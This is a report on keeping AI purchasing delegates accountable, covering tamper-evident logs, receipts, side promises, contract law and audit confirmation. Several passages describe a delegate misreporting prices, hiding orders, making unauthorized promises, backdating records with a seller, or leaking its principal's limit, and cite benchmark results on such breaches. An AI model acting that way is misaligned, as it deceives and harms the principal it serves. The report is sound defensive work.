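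This works much better if the manager approves the final terms. AP2's built-in limits don't check whether a returns policy is good, so a delegate acting alone could accept a three-day returns window and stay within every limit. The approval screen also needs to show those terms. The one in the rabbit example lists each item's name, quantity and price, and the total. If the firm used a screen like that for the chairs, the manager could see the correct total of $7,460, approve the order, and sign the promise about desks without having read it.

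## Delivering records to the principal and keeping them complete

Under AP2, the firm's only copy of the seller's full signed order goes to the delegate. The delegate can't forge the seller's signature, but it could misreport the price and hide this by withholding the order from the manager.

### Three routes to the firm

The easiest way to deliver the order is through the delegate. This works with any seller, and the signature stops the delegate from changing the order on the way. But the delegate can lose the order or claim that no deal closed, and the operator can intercept it. The firm would probably find out about the purchase when a charge of $7,460 appeared on its card. The promise about desks doesn't produce a charge, so nothing would prompt anyone to look for it.

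The seller can also send the order straight to the firm. Most online shops already email a confirmation, so this adds only a signature and an address the delegate doesn't control. The address is harder to get right, because sellers usually take it from whoever fills in the checkout form, and a hijacked delegate could enter its own. A firm can give its regular suppliers an address in advance. A new supplier has to get the address from something the delegate can't edit, such as a mandate the firm has signed.

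The third route is a shared log. The seller publishes the order there, usually encrypted or as a hash, and the firm searches for it later. The seller doesn't need to know how to reach the firm, but the firm depends on the company that runs the log (its host).

| Route | Who can keep the order from the firm | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Through the delegate | The delegate or the operator | A charge or a delivery with no matching order |
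| Directly from the seller | The seller, or a delegate that gave a false address | The same |
| Through a shared log | The seller, by not publishing, or the host, by not returning the order | The same, or another copy of the log |

Direct delivery is probably enough for a firm with a few dozen regular suppliers. A log becomes more useful when delegates buy from sellers the firm has never heard of, or when the firm needs to show an outsider that an order existed on a certain date.

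### Hash chains and Merkle trees

A *tamper-evident log* is a list of records built so that readers can detect later changes or deletions. Suppose one contains four of the firm's orders, for paper, chairs, lamps and a printer.

In a hash chain, each hash covers a record and the hash before it. Hash 1 covers the paper order, hash 2 covers hash 1 and the chair order, and so on up to hash 4. If someone later changes the chair total to $7,200, hashes 2, 3 and 4 all change, and a firm that saved hash 4 will notice.

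A firm that saved nothing won't notice if the host changes a record, because the host can recompute the whole chain. The host can also cut the printer order off the end, and the remaining three records will still verify. Proofs are long, too. To show that the chair order belongs to the chain, the host must supply hash 1 and at least a hash for every later record, which could take 32 MB in a chain of a million records.

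A Merkle tree shortens the proofs by hashing the records in pairs, then hashing pairs of those hashes, until one hash (the root) covers everything:

```
              root
            /      \
          AB        CD
         /  \      /  \
        A    B    C    D
        |    |    |    |
     paper chairs lamps printer
```

Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define these hashes as follows, where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data:

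$$A = H(\texttt{0x00} \,\|\, \text{record 1}), \qquad AB = H(\texttt{0x01} \,\|\, A \,\|\, B)$$

The first byte marks whether the input is a record or a pair of hashes. Without it, someone could join hashes A and B and pass the result off as a record, because it would have the same hash as the pair.

An *inclusion proof* is a short set of hashes showing that one record is in the log. For the chair order, the host supplies A and CD. The firm then:

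1. hashes its own copy of the order to get B
2. hashes A with B to get AB
3. hashes AB with CD and compares the result with the root that the host has signed

If they match, the log contains the chair order exactly as the firm has it. The firm learns nothing about the other three orders, which matters if they belong to other customers.

A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log extends an older one. Suppose the firm saved the root when the log contained only the first three orders, so that root was the hash of AB and C. After the printer order arrives, the host supplies AB, C and D. The firm hashes AB with C and should get its saved root. It then hashes C with D to get CD, and hashes AB with CD, which should give the new root. If both match, the first three orders are unchanged and in the same place. Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures* advises readers to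 keep their own copies of old roots because they need one to make this comparison.

Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. Quipu-Log, a software project for audit logs, gives the proof size for a million records as 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. A consistency proof needs at most one more hash.

### Why a log needs witnesses

Both proofs connect records to a root, but the firm gets the root from the host, and a dishonest host can keep two trees. Suppose the host is working with the operator. When the seller publishes the chair order, the host returns a root and a valid inclusion proof. The host gives the firm a different root, for a tree that contains only the paper, lamps and printer, so the firm searches for the chairs and finds nothing. The host can extend both trees indefinitely, and the consistency proofs for each will verify.

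Laurie and colleagues concede that a log can defeat their checks in this way, so its users have to trust it. Readers could expose the trick by comparing the roots they have received, but the specification doesn't define how.

Witnesses do this comparison routinely. *CLL* (Mih, 2026), a draft on logs for locally kept records, defines a witness as a party, other than the log's operator, that receives signed snapshots of the log, checks that each is consistent with earlier ones, and then keeps or countersigns them. If the firm and the seller both require a signature from the same honest witness, the host can't maintain two histories, because the witness will sign only one.

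Readers do need to have a witness in common. A message on the mailing list of Sigsum, a transparency-log project, points out that if two readers trust separate sets of witnesses, the log could show each set a different tree without anyone noticing. A simple fix is for everyone to require signatures from at least three of the same five witnesses, since any two groups of three share a member, though that member still has to be honest.

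Some of the public infrastructure is unfinished. IPng's *Certificate Transparency* page lists the testing and staging witnesses as running and the production witness as under construction.

### Certificate Transparency and SCITT

Certificate Transparency is the established example of such a log. Websites prove their identity with certificates from certification authorities, but a careless or hacked authority can give a criminal a certificate for a bank's domain. Authorities therefore publish the certificates they issue in public logs, where the bank can look for any it didn't request.

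The log doesn't stop a bad certificate. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* compares an unwatched log to shop security cameras whose footage nobody checks. A log of deals would likewise do little for a firm that never searches it for its orders.

Laurie and colleagues' Certificate Transparency requires a monitor, meaning anyone who watches a log, to inspect every new entry rather than rely on the host's search function. The monitor also checks that the entries produce the root the host signed, so the host can't leave one out of the download.

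However, a log may at first return only a signed promise to add a certificate within a fixed time, so a bad certificate could be in use for up to twice that time before anyone can find it. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, writes that users of newer transparency logs check inclusion proofs instead of promises. A log of deals should also use inclusion proofs. Otherwise, a seller could show that it had submitted an order that the firm couldn't yet find.

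Certificate Transparency 2.0 is an experimental specification. A newer IETF draft makes logging part of issuing a certificate. Each certificate would contain an inclusion proof and signatures from outside parties that check the log, so an authority couldn't issue a valid certificate without logging it. A purchasing template could likewise treat an order as signed only once it had an inclusion proof.

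The IETF's work on Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) extends the idea to other signed statements. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), which the IETF published in June, describes the design. An issuer signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service, which verifies the signature and checks the statement against the service's published rules. The service then adds the statement to a log and returns a signed inclusion proof that anyone with the service's public key can check offline. Birkholz and colleagues call this proof a receipt, but it isn't evidence that a sale took place.

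The design was intended for software suppliers, but much of it would suit the chair order. The seller could register a hash of the order to keep the price private, and could register the same statement with several services. Each statement has one issuer, so the firm and the seller would each register one. Birkholz and colleagues allow several issuers to make the same statement about one item to show that they agree.

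According to the IETF standard, a registered statement can still be false, like any signed statement, and issuers can register some statements and not others. Under the standard, readers therefore shouldn't accept a signed statement without proof of registration from a service they trust. This protects a firm from unregistered documents that the seller wants it to accept, but does little when the seller wants to hide a document, such as an amendment that extended the return window.

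An individual draft at the IETF applies SCITT to AI agents. It chains the receipts for an agent's actions to fix their order, then registers them with an outside service so that nobody can remove the latest ones without detection.

### How Sello delivers a receipt

Sello, the protocol that Figuera proposes, is designed for services that don't know whose agent is calling. For the chairs, it would work like this:

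1. The firm gives its delegate an access token, a signed file that lets it use the seller's service. The token contains the firm's public encryption key and a list of logs.
2. The delegate presents the token. The seller's service checks the signature on it, then carries out the request or refuses it.
3. The service writes a receipt with the type of action, the time, hashes of the input and output, and the result, which can be "success", "error" or "denied".
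4. The service encrypts the receipt to the firm's key and signs the encrypted version.
5. The service publishes it to one of the listed logs, labeled with a hash of the token.
6. The firm hashes its own copy of the token and searches the logs for that label. It checks the inclusion proof and the seller's signature, then decrypts the receipt.

The token solves the false-address problem because a delegate that replaced the firm's key would break the token's signature. Figuera found no precedent for the mechanism in the main standards for access tokens and believes it is new.

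The method works only if the firm, or someone independent, issues the tokens. An operator that issued its own could insert its own encryption key, and the firm would be unable to read the receipts. The firm should also keep a copy of each token to search with.

Tokens can also reveal too much. The label and the signing service's identity aren't encrypted, and Figuera notes that anyone with a token can find every receipt linked to it. A seller gets the token during the negotiation. If the delegate had used the same token with two rival sellers, the first seller could see that the delegate had shopped around and perhaps guess how keen it was to buy. Using a separate token for each seller would prevent this.

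To check a signature, the firm looks up the seller's public key in a signed registry, which Figuera describes as a stopgap. A thief who steals the seller's signing key can put any date on a forged receipt but can't change when the log added it. Sello therefore rejects receipts logged at or after the time the key was revoked. Forgeries logged between the theft and the revocation still pass.

Besides the hashes, the format has an optional field where the service can add anything. A seller could put the whole signed term sheet there, readable only by the firm. Sello would then deliver the deal record as well as evidence that a call took place.

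Figuera measured a standard receipt at 467 bytes. In ten runs of 1,000 receipts each, the median time was about 0.45 ms to create a receipt and about 0.28 ms to verify one. About one in a hundred took more than 1.5 ms to create or 1.0 ms to verify. He used an Apple M2 laptop that was also running other tasks, so a dedicated server might be faster. He estimated that a firm could check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds of computing time.

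However, the test used a mock log inside the same program. The figures leave out the network, the wait for a real log to add the receipt, and the search. A real log of a million entries would also need a 640-byte inclusion proof, which is larger than the receipt. Even so, this overhead is trivial for an office purchase. The main obstacle is the lack of adoption that Figuera reports.

### Proving that nothing is missing

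*Completeness* means that no record belonging to a set has been left out. An inclusion proof doesn't establish completeness. In Figuera's example, a log contains twenty matching receipts and the host returns ten. All ten verify, and the reader can't tell that the other ten exist.

A search can miss receipts even when no one is dishonest. The firm may have searched the wrong log, or the search index may not cover the label. Figuera says this could happen with Rekor, the log that Sello uses as its reference, without extra software.

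Searching for receipts won't reveal a purchase from a seller that doesn't issue them, or a deal the delegate made by email. Figuera suggests "heartbeat" receipts, which chosen services would publish every few seconds during a session whether or not the delegate called them. A gap would suggest that someone was blocking receipts, but the operator could interfere with the heartbeats too. Heartbeats also wouldn't reveal a purchase from a seller outside the chosen group. A colluding seller is even harder to catch, since it can withhold the real receipt as well as sign a false one.

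Figuera lists three remedies for withheld search results. In the first, the host signs a statement that its answer contains all the matching entries as of a certain log size. The host can still lie, but it risks being caught if the seller later produces an inclusion proof for a receipt that should have been in the answer. The proof and the signed statement together would show that the answer was false. Figuera sees SCITT's interface specification as a step in this direction. The May draft of that specification, IETF's *SCRAPI* (2026), mentions registration, receipts and the publication of keys as examples of its scope, but not signed search results.

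A proof would be better than a signed promise, and a *verifiable map*, which Certificate Transparency also describes, can provide one. Each label has one fixed place in the map's tree. The host has to prove what is at the firm's place, or that the place is empty, so it can't leave out a receipt that the map contains. Somebody still has to check that every receipt in the log reached the map. Transparency.dev's *Verifiable Index* is meant to make both the lookup and the building of the index checkable, but its developers call it an experiment and say it isn't on their near-term roadmap.

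The second remedy is to download the whole log, confirm that it produces the witnessed root, and search it locally. The host then can't hide anything that is in the tree. A log of 100 million Sello receipts would take about 47 GB before counting any proofs. That is manageable for a company that monitors logs for many clients, but far too much to download for one order of chairs. If the firm hires such a company, it has to trust that company's search instead of the host's, but it can at least choose the company.

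The third option is to use several logs. The seller publishes each receipt to every log and the firm searches them all, so one dishonest host can't hide a receipt. This takes fairly little extra work, but the seller has to do it, and the logs need different owners.

None of the three detects a seller that published nothing. A simpler measure is for the seller to number the orders it signs for each customer. If the firm has orders 1, 2 and 4, it knows to ask for order 3, whether the delegate, the operator or the log's host withheld it. This works on all three delivery routes and needs no log.

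The number has to be inside the signed terms, and the numbering has to run per firm rather than per account. Otherwise an operator could open a second account with the seller, where the numbering would start again at 1. A firm that has orders 1 to 4 can't tell that order 5 is missing until order 6 arrives, so the seller should also send a signed monthly statement with the last number it used. A colluding seller could still leave the chair order unnumbered, and the firm would see no gap.

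Numbering can't reveal a seller the firm doesn't know about. The firm's bank records are more useful for that, because any payment without a matching order is worth investigating. For ordinary office purchases, a firm that receives numbered orders directly and compares them with its payments would catch most of what it would with a log, at much lower cost.

### Why a seller would issue receipts

Figuera says no service would issue Sello receipts in 2026, because no law, commercial pressure or customer demand pushes services to do so. He suggests three things that could change this.

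The first is a legal duty. He cites the EU AI Act, which requires automatic logging for high-risk AI systems and makes the organizations that deploy them keep records for six months. But an agent that buys office furniture is unlikely to count as high-risk, and these duties fall on whoever supplies or uses the AI system, which in the chair purchase means the operator or the firm. Lawmakers would have to write a separate duty to make sellers sign anything.

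Buyers may also come to trust sellers that issue receipts and pay them more. Figuera expects this to be slow, since buyers first have to learn what the receipts are for. Delegates might speed it up if firms told them to prefer sellers that sign their orders, but one firm's preference won't change what a large retailer does.

Tying payment to receipts looks more promising, and Certificate Transparency relies on a similar incentive. Laurie and colleagues expected certificate issuers to be strongly motivated to use the logs because browsers would reject unlogged certificates. A firm could similarly pay an invoice only if it has received a signed order by a route the delegate doesn't control. Many accounts departments already refuse invoices without a purchase order number, so this would be a modest change. A large buyer could impose this rule on its suppliers without waiting for a law or a new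 protocol, while smaller firms would need a marketplace or payment company to do it for them.

The rule is harder to apply when the delegate pays by card at checkout, because the payment goes through before anyone at the firm looks for the order. The wallet or bank would have to hold the payment until the firm's own system confirmed that the signed order had arrived.

Payment also gives the seller a reason to sign only what it needs to get paid. For the chairs, it needs to sign only an order for $7,460, and it would save money by leaving out the two-year replacement its agent promised in the chat.

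## Side promises and other facts a valid record misses

In the chair deal, the seller promised two years of free replacement and the delegate promised first choice for desks, but only in the chat. If the order has no field for either promise, both sides' hashes still match, both signatures verify, and the payment receipt refers to the right order, because none of these checks covers the chat.

The replacement promise helps the firm and the desk promise burdens it, so the firm would like a court to count the first and ignore the second, while the seller would like the reverse. The outcome depends on contract law, and often on whether the order contains one particular sentence.

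### When the written terms win

That sentence is a *merger clause*, a contract term saying that the written document is the whole agreement. It works with the parol evidence rule, which limits the use of earlier or spoken agreements to change a written contract. For sales of goods in the United States, the rule is in section 2-202 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model law that each state enacts separately. Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 2-202* reproduces New York's version.

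Under that text, a court first considers whether the parties meant the order to be the final version of the terms it contains. If they did, neither side can contradict those terms with an earlier agreement or a spoken one made at the same time. The firm then couldn't use the chat to show that the price included delivery.

The court then considers whether the parties also meant the order to be complete. If they didn't, either side may prove "consistent additional terms". Free replacement of a broken chair doesn't obviously conflict with a 14-day return window, so the firm could try to prove that promise from the chat. The seller could try the same with the desks. If the order is complete, the court excludes both promises. A merger clause is the usual way to show that the order is complete.

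Trade custom and the parties' past dealings can still matter when an order is complete. If the seller had replaced broken chairs free after the firm's last three orders, the firm could rely on that history. A delegate that keeps finding new sellers leaves its principal with less history to rely on.

Since 3 June 2026, New York's text has used "record" instead of "writing", which suits a JSON file better. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 2-202* still uses "writing", though separate laws on electronic transactions make the difference small.

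The rule doesn't cover promises made after signing, which change the deal instead of forming part of it. The parties can agree that only another signed record may change the deal, and a purchasing template should include that term. Two software agents can negotiate and sign within a second, so whether a promise came before or after the signature may depend on which party's clock the court accepts.

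Courts also generally admit evidence that one side lied to get the other to sign, but a broken promise alone doesn't prove fraud. The firm would typically have to show that the seller never meant to honour the replacement promise. If a language model improvised the promise and nobody at the seller knew about it, it is hard to say whether the seller meant to honour it.

### Buying from abroad

If the seller is in Italy, the purchase could fall under the UN Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods (CISG), which covers sales between businesses in different member countries unless they opt out. Under Article 8, courts must interpret a party's words and conduct by what that party intended, if the other side knew that intent or could not have been unaware of it. Otherwise, courts must interpret them as a reasonable person in the other side's position would have understood them.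 In both cases, courts must consider the negotiations.

Judge Birch (1998) applied this article for a US federal appeals court in *MCC-Marble Ceramic Center, Inc. versus Ceramica Nuova D'Agostino, S.p.A*. The president of MCC, a Florida tile retailer, agreed on a purchase with D'Agostino, an Italian manufacturer, at a trade fair in 1990. He then signed D'Agostino's printed order form, just above a line accepting the conditions on the back. Those conditions required written complaints about defects within ten days and let D'Agostino cancel orders if MCC paid late.

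The companies later disputed unfilled orders, unpaid bills and the quality of the tiles. MCC had apparently complained about the tiles, but never in writing. Its president swore that neither side had meant the conditions on the back to apply, and the two people who had represented D'Agostino at the fair supported his account. The trial court ruled for D'Agostino on the printed terms. Birch's court reversed that ruling because article 8 required the trial court to consider the sworn statements, and held that the parol evidence rule doesn't apply under the convention.

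MCC won only the chance to continue its case. Birch noted that a court might find the sworn statements unbelievable, and that few buyers will have the seller's own negotiators on their side. Another appeals court had suggested in 1993 that the parol evidence rule applies even under the convention, though Birch found little analysis behind that view. Cross's *Parol Evidence Under the CISG* questions the praise Birch's decision usually receives.

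A chat log makes article 8 easier to apply in one respect, because the seller can hardly claim to have been unaware of a promise that its own agent typed. But the article also depends on what each party intended, and the firm's manager never saw the chat. It is unclear whose intention a court should look for if only software took part.

Birch advises companies that want to keep such evidence out to use a merger clause. The field `"governing_law": "US-NY"` may not exclude the convention. The convention is part of US law, so courts have often held that choosing a state's law doesn't by itself exclude it.

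### Whether the delegate could bind the firm

Nobody at the firm told the delegate that it could promise desks, but the firm may still be bound. Under the doctrine of *apparent authority*, a principal can be held to an agent's unauthorized promise if the principal's own conduct made the agent's authority look real. According to an EBSCO reference article, the principal bears this risk as long as the other side acted reasonably.

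An English court recently applied the doctrine to a human signatory. According to Legal 500's *Who Can Bind Your Business?* (2026), a company in the Shapoorji Pallonji construction group tried to escape an indemnity by arguing that the "Manager" who signed it was not a manager and had no authority. The court found that the company had authorized him, and that his apparent authority would have been enough anyway. The company hurt its case by not calling him as a witness. A firm can't call an AI delegate as a witness, so it needs to keep the dated instructions it gave it.

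*The Bot Gave Away the Store*, in the Syracuse Journal of Science and Technology Law, argues that existing doctrine covers promises by customer-service bots, without treating software as a legal person. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) are more cautious. They think agency law identifies the right problems, such as unclear authority, but that incentives and penalties designed for human agents suit software poorly. They would build more of the limits on AI agents into the interfaces those agents use.

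In the desk case, both views support telling the seller what the delegate is allowed to do. If the seller had received an AP2 mandate for 40 chairs at up to $7,500, it would struggle to argue that it reasonably thought the delegate could promise it the firm's next desk purchase. The firm's best defence may be that the promise is vague.

The seller has a similar problem with the replacement promise. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes the case of Jake Moffatt. Air Canada's chatbot told him he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards, but no such policy existed. A British Columbia tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and ordered the airline to pay him C$812.02. This was a small-claims decision based on misrepresentation, so it doesn't establish that a chatbot's promise becomes a contract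 term.

The firm may have another route. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* points out that a company may face a claim from someone who relied on its chatbot's statement, even if the chatbot had no authority to change the contract. The firm's manager could plausibly claim such reliance, because the delegate's closing message mentioned the two-year replacement. A merger clause in the signed order would make that reliance look less reasonable.

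### A field that says "none"

A template could require both sides to enter "none" in the `other_promises` field if they have nothing to list. In the chair deal, a signed "none" would work much like a merger clause. It would help the firm resist a claim about the desks, but the firm would probably lose its free replacements. In New York, a sufficiently specific statement that the buyer relied on no outside promises can even defeat a later fraud claim.

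The delegate may enter "none" in the field for side promises because it is the easiest valid value. Sellers may come to insist on "none", since it is their agents who make promises to close a sale. A firm that adds the field to protect itself from its own delegate could therefore end up protecting its suppliers.

Company auditors already rely on signed statements like this one, and the case of Informix, a Californian database company, shows how they can fail. Informix counted revenue as soon as a customer signed a software license contract that met certain conditions. Under pressure to meet quarterly targets, some of its salespeople and managers persuaded resellers to sign by offering concessions, such as refunds or more time to pay, in side agreements often called side letters. These could largely undo the sale recorded in the contract.

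The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces company accounting rules, found in *Informix Corporation* (2000) that employees offered the same pending customer deal to three resellers as an inducement in one quarter of 1995, and that Informix counted revenue from all three. It also found that a 1996 side agreement let a reseller cancel a $6 million commitment, worth more than 14% of pretax income for the quarter. Informix settled without admitting or denying the findings.

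Informix restated its 1996 result from a profit of $97.8 million to a loss of $73.6 million. The side letters caused only part of the difference, since backdated contracts and other improper accounting also contributed.

Before that, managers had limited an internal investigation to five customers and to whether the formal contracts were enforceable. A law firm found that they were. A signature check on the chair order has the same weakness, because it can confirm the order but miss everything that changes it.

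According to the SEC's *Complaint* against Phillip White, the chief executive, the auditor wanted written confirmation in March 1997 that none of the 1996 revenue was subject to refund or any other concession, and White signed it. According to the complaint, he learned of the two side agreements at the centre of the case only that summer, so he may have believed the statement when he signed it.

In June, the auditor learned that a side letter gave a Japanese customer two years to pay for a $4.7 million contract. The Department of Justice's *Indictment* names the customer as Fujitsu. The auditor would require new accounts unless Fujitsu gave up the side letter without getting anything in return. White flew to Tokyo and got a signed cancellation on 4 July. In exchange, Informix agreed to buy about $3 million of goods and services from Fujitsu, matching what Fujitsu still owed.

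White gave the auditor the cancellation and hid the purchase agreement. When a colleague asked what the cancellation had cost, he said only "a lot of aggravation". A week later he signed another letter, this time confirming that nothing important had changed. He pleaded guilty to one count of securities fraud in December 2003, according to the SEC's *Phillip E. White*, and settled the civil case without admitting or denying its allegations.

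Fujitsu's cancellation letter was genuine, so checking its signature would not have exposed the other half of the bargain. Informix's finance staff found the purchase agreement within weeks, but by then Hewlett-Packard, which had a hidden right to cancel a $6.4 million contract, was demanding its money back. A firm tends to learn of a promise that burdens it when the other side tries to collect, so the chair seller will probably call about the desks but has no reason to call about the free replacements.

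### Four remedies for side promises

| Remedy | What it catches | Cost | How an outside channel defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A signed "no other promises" statement | Promises that an agent remembers and is willing to list | Can cancel useful promises too | Someone makes a new promise by phone after signing |
| A jointly signed hash of the transcript | Later edits to the chat | Proving one line may expose the whole negotiation | A promise sent by email isn't in the transcript |
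| Structured messages only | Promises that have no field, which agents can't send | Rules out unusual terms | The seller's salesperson writes to the manager |
| Software that searches the transcript | Promises in recognizable words | Whoever runs it reads everything, and false alarms delay deals | The software never sees the other conversation |

The signed statement takes little effort, and if it is false, the injured side can point to it. It works best if somebody checks the chat first, because otherwise the agents are signing from memory.

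**A transcript hash** could use the same kind of chain as a tamper-evident log. After each message, both agents would compute

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, m_i)$$

where $m_i$ is the latest message, $h_{i-1}$ is the previous hash, and the chain starts from the order number. They would stop if their results differed. The last hash would go into the term sheet, and both sides would sign it. The operator could then no longer remove the line about desks without breaking the match, and the seller couldn't deny its replacement promise. The firm would still need its own copy of the chat.

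To prove the replacement promise with this chain, the firm would have to show an arbitrator the whole chat, perhaps including the highest price it was willing to pay. A Merkle tree would let the firm reveal a single message with an inclusion proof. Each message would need a random value attached, as in AP2's signed checkout, to stop outsiders from guessing the message's contents. A single message can mislead if, for example, the next one said "subject to my manager's approval", so the arbitrator should be able to demand the surrounding messages.

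A party might also argue that signing the transcript's hash makes the whole chat part of the contract, because a term sheet can bring in a seller's standard terms by including their hash. The template should say whether the transcript is only evidence or also a source of terms.

**Structured messages** prevent more side promises but detect fewer of them. In Liu's negotiation benchmark, each turn contains one action from a short list, such as "propose", "accept" or "share document", and a free-text message. Without the free-text message, a delegate would have nowhere to type the promise about desks. Removing it would work for catalog chairs, where price, quantity and date cover most of the deal, but would work poorly for a dispute about a damaged delivery, where the parties have to explain what happened.

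The travel contract that Ciliberto and colleagues describe goes further by letting the agent reach the outside world only through the contract's tools. The agent can't send a private email, but people at the two companies still can. Structured fields can also carry hidden information. Liu cites research on how a series of offers can reveal a negotiator's limit. Two agents could also treat a price ending in seven cents as a promise about desks.

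**Searching the transcript** is easier when the target is specific. Liu's benchmark detects a disclosed limit when the exact amount appears in the same sentence as wording such as "the lowest we can accept", though Liu had to adjust the rule after it flagged sentences that only repeated the other side's offer. Promises are harder to find because they have no fixed amount or wording. "We'd look after you if one broke" might be a replacement promise, but it contains neither "free" nor "replace". A language model would probably recognize it, but it should only raise flags, as with a seller's PDF.

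The search should run before anyone signs, while the agents can still move a promise into the order or withdraw it. For a $7,460 order, that search and the "no other promises" field are probably enough. The field should allow "none" only if the search finds nothing. The firm could also notify its regular sellers that it accepts no commitments outside a signed order. The notice wouldn't stop anyone from making a promise by phone, but it would make a claim of apparent authority much weaker.

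### Other facts outside the record

**Better offers** that the customer could have obtained don't appear in a signed deal. In some of Liu's scenarios, a company's agent calls its offer final and denies that the customer can appeal, although an appeal route exists. A scripted delegate that shared useful evidence and appealed in such cases got the right outcome without breaching a duty in 92% of all test scenarios. Scripted delegates that did neither and conceded in fixed steps did so in 13–15%. Both kinds could produce a valid settlement, but the customer couldn't tell from it that the second kind had never presented useful evidence, such as a receipt.

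A valid record can also miss **leaked confidences**. Liu reran the careful scripted delegate with one added sentence revealing its principal's limit. Its average share of the available gain fell from 0.70 to zero, because Liu's unusually ruthless counterparty then offered exactly that limit. The 17 language models revealed the limit in 2–80% of episodes, which helps explain why 48% of their agreements breached a duty. A leaked medical diagnosis might not change the price, so comparing prices wouldn't expose the leak.

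**Both agents can sign a false record.** Informix's staff backdated contracts to place sales in an earlier quarter, and in at least one case the contract was actually signed about a month late. Two purchasing agents could do the same. If the manager lowers the chair budget from $7,500 to $7,000 on Thursday, the agents could sign the $7,460 order on Friday and date it Wednesday. An outside time stamp would expose the false date.

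A bargain split across two contracts is harder to detect. One Informix reseller agreed to buy $2.5 million of software only after Informix agreed to buy $2 million of computer hardware, some of it obsolete, from the reseller. Each contract could look normal on its own. In the chair deal, the seller could charge $180 a chair instead of $170 and pay the operator the extra $10 as a "referral fee". The operator could tell the delegate to prefer that seller without mentioning the fee. The signed order would correctly show $180, so the firm would need other sellers' prices or the operator's accounts to find the kickback.

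**The parties may understand the same terms differently.** MCC's president couldn't read the Italian form he signed, and Birch found it "nothing short of astounding" that he expected not to be bound by it. A delegate can read Italian, but that won't help a manager who approves the order without a translation. Plain English can also be ambiguous. If 30 chairs arrive on 10 March and the other ten on 15 March, the parties could honestly disagree about whether "14 days from delivery" means that returns for the first batch close on 24 March or on 29 March.

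**The goods may never arrive, or may not work.** At the end of 1996, Informix recorded a $9.2 million software sale to a computer manufacturer before delivering the code. In January it delivered a test version that didn't run on the manufacturer's machines, and it didn't deliver usable code until more than six months after the end of the year. A delivery receipt signed in January could have been genuine even though the code didn't work. Holding the payment until the goods work, as the Airlock does with the travel agency's fee, would protect the buyer better. For the chairs, a carrier's scan can show that 40 boxes reached the office, but somebody has to open them to check what's inside.

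## How well counterparty confirmation works in auditing and finance

Auditors were asking the other party to confirm a deal long before software began making purchases. If a company's books show that a customer owes it $7,460, the auditor can write to the customer and ask whether that is correct. This is called *confirmation*, and it is much like a manager checking a delegate's report with the seller.

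### What auditors have to do

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing public companies in the United States. Its standard on confirmation, *AS 2310* (2023), applies to audits of fiscal years ending on or after 15 June 2025.

Most of the rules keep the company out of the exchange. The auditor has to choose which items to confirm, and has to send requests to the customer or bank and receive replies directly. If a customer sends its reply to the company by mistake, the auditor has to ask for it again, and a reply given only by phone doesn't count as a reply. An outside service may carry the messages unless the company could override the service's controls, for instance as a part owner. By the same reasoning, the manager shouldn't let the operator carry questions to the chair seller.

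The auditor also has to consider whether the person replying knows the facts and has a reason to misrepresent them. The PCAOB lists signs that somebody may have intercepted a request or altered the reply, such as a reply that comes from a different address, has no signature, or contains nothing to connect it with the auditor's request.

A request can take three forms. A *positive* request asks for a reply in every case, and usually states the balance and asks whether it is right. A *blank* request is a positive request that asks the customer to fill in the balance. A *negative* request states the balance and asks for a reply only if it is wrong.

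The PCAOB considers blank confirmation forms potentially more reliable than filled-in ones, but notes that fewer people may answer them because they take more work. It doesn't accept negative confirmation requests alone as sufficient evidence. Combined with other tests, they may be enough if, for example, the risk of error is low and the auditor has tested the company's controls, or if there are many small, similar accounts and few are likely to be wrong.

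For cash and customer debts, the auditor must either use confirmation or look directly at an outside party's records, such as those on a bank's secure website. If experience shows that neither is feasible for customer debts, the auditor may use a fallback. For complex or unusual deals that carry a significant risk of misstatement, the auditor should consider asking the other side about the terms, including any suspected side agreements.

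### Sending out wrong balances

A customer who returns a confirmation marked "correct" may have checked the balance or may have signed without looking, which the Journal of Accountancy calls "say yes" behavior. An auditor can't tell which happened, but a researcher can by sending out wrong balances. Yeary (1975) points out in *An Empirical Study of Nonsampling Errors in the Confirmation of Accounts Receivable* that people who haven't looked at their records could correct a wrong balance only by luck.

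Sauls tested confirmation requests on savers at a university credit union and borrowers at a large Chicago bank for a 1969 thesis, *On the Problems of Nonresponse and Improper Response to Confirmation Requests*. Of the 59 savers who got a wrong balance, 45 corrected it, nine replied without correcting it, and five never replied. So one in six replies left the error uncorrected, and an auditor would have had no way to tell which ones.

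These were small samples from more than fifty years ago, and the savers were reading about their own money. A clerk who handles hundreds of supplier accounts might have better records but less interest in any one balance.

The direction of the error may also have mattered. Six of the 29 savers whose balance was too high let it pass, compared with three of the 30 whose balance was too low, but that gap could easily be due to chance. At the bank, Sauls tested borrowers with loan balances that were too high. None who answered the first request let the error pass, but 17 didn't answer it. Later audit research found that people catch errors in one direction better than in the other. A chair seller would probably object to an order that left out its $260 delivery charge, but might be slower to object to one that included the charge twice.

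The bank's figures also show why silence is weak evidence. Of 100 borrowers who got a request with the right balance, 51 didn't answer the first letter, even though it asked for a reply. An auditor using negative requests would have counted all 51 as agreeing, as well as the 17 who said nothing about a balance that was too high.

Sauls also tried blank forms, which got noticeably fewer answers:

| Accounts | Answered when the form stated the balance | Answered when the form was blank |
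|---|---|---|
| Credit union savings | 96% | 78% |
| Bank loans | 72% | 43% |

Even so, Sauls recommended blank forms as the immediate remedy, mailed in large enough numbers to make up for the missing replies. People who fill in a balance themselves will normally take it from their own records, unless they phone the company under audit and ask what to write.

Respondents could also guess. Yeary describes a survey by Maynes, published in 1968, that asked credit union members for their balances. Maynes told one group to consult their records and the other not to. Among those who answered, 85% of the first group and 49% of the second gave a savings balance within 1% of the true figure. Nearly half of the people answering from memory were therefore close enough to sound convincing, so it is worth asking for the document as well as the number.

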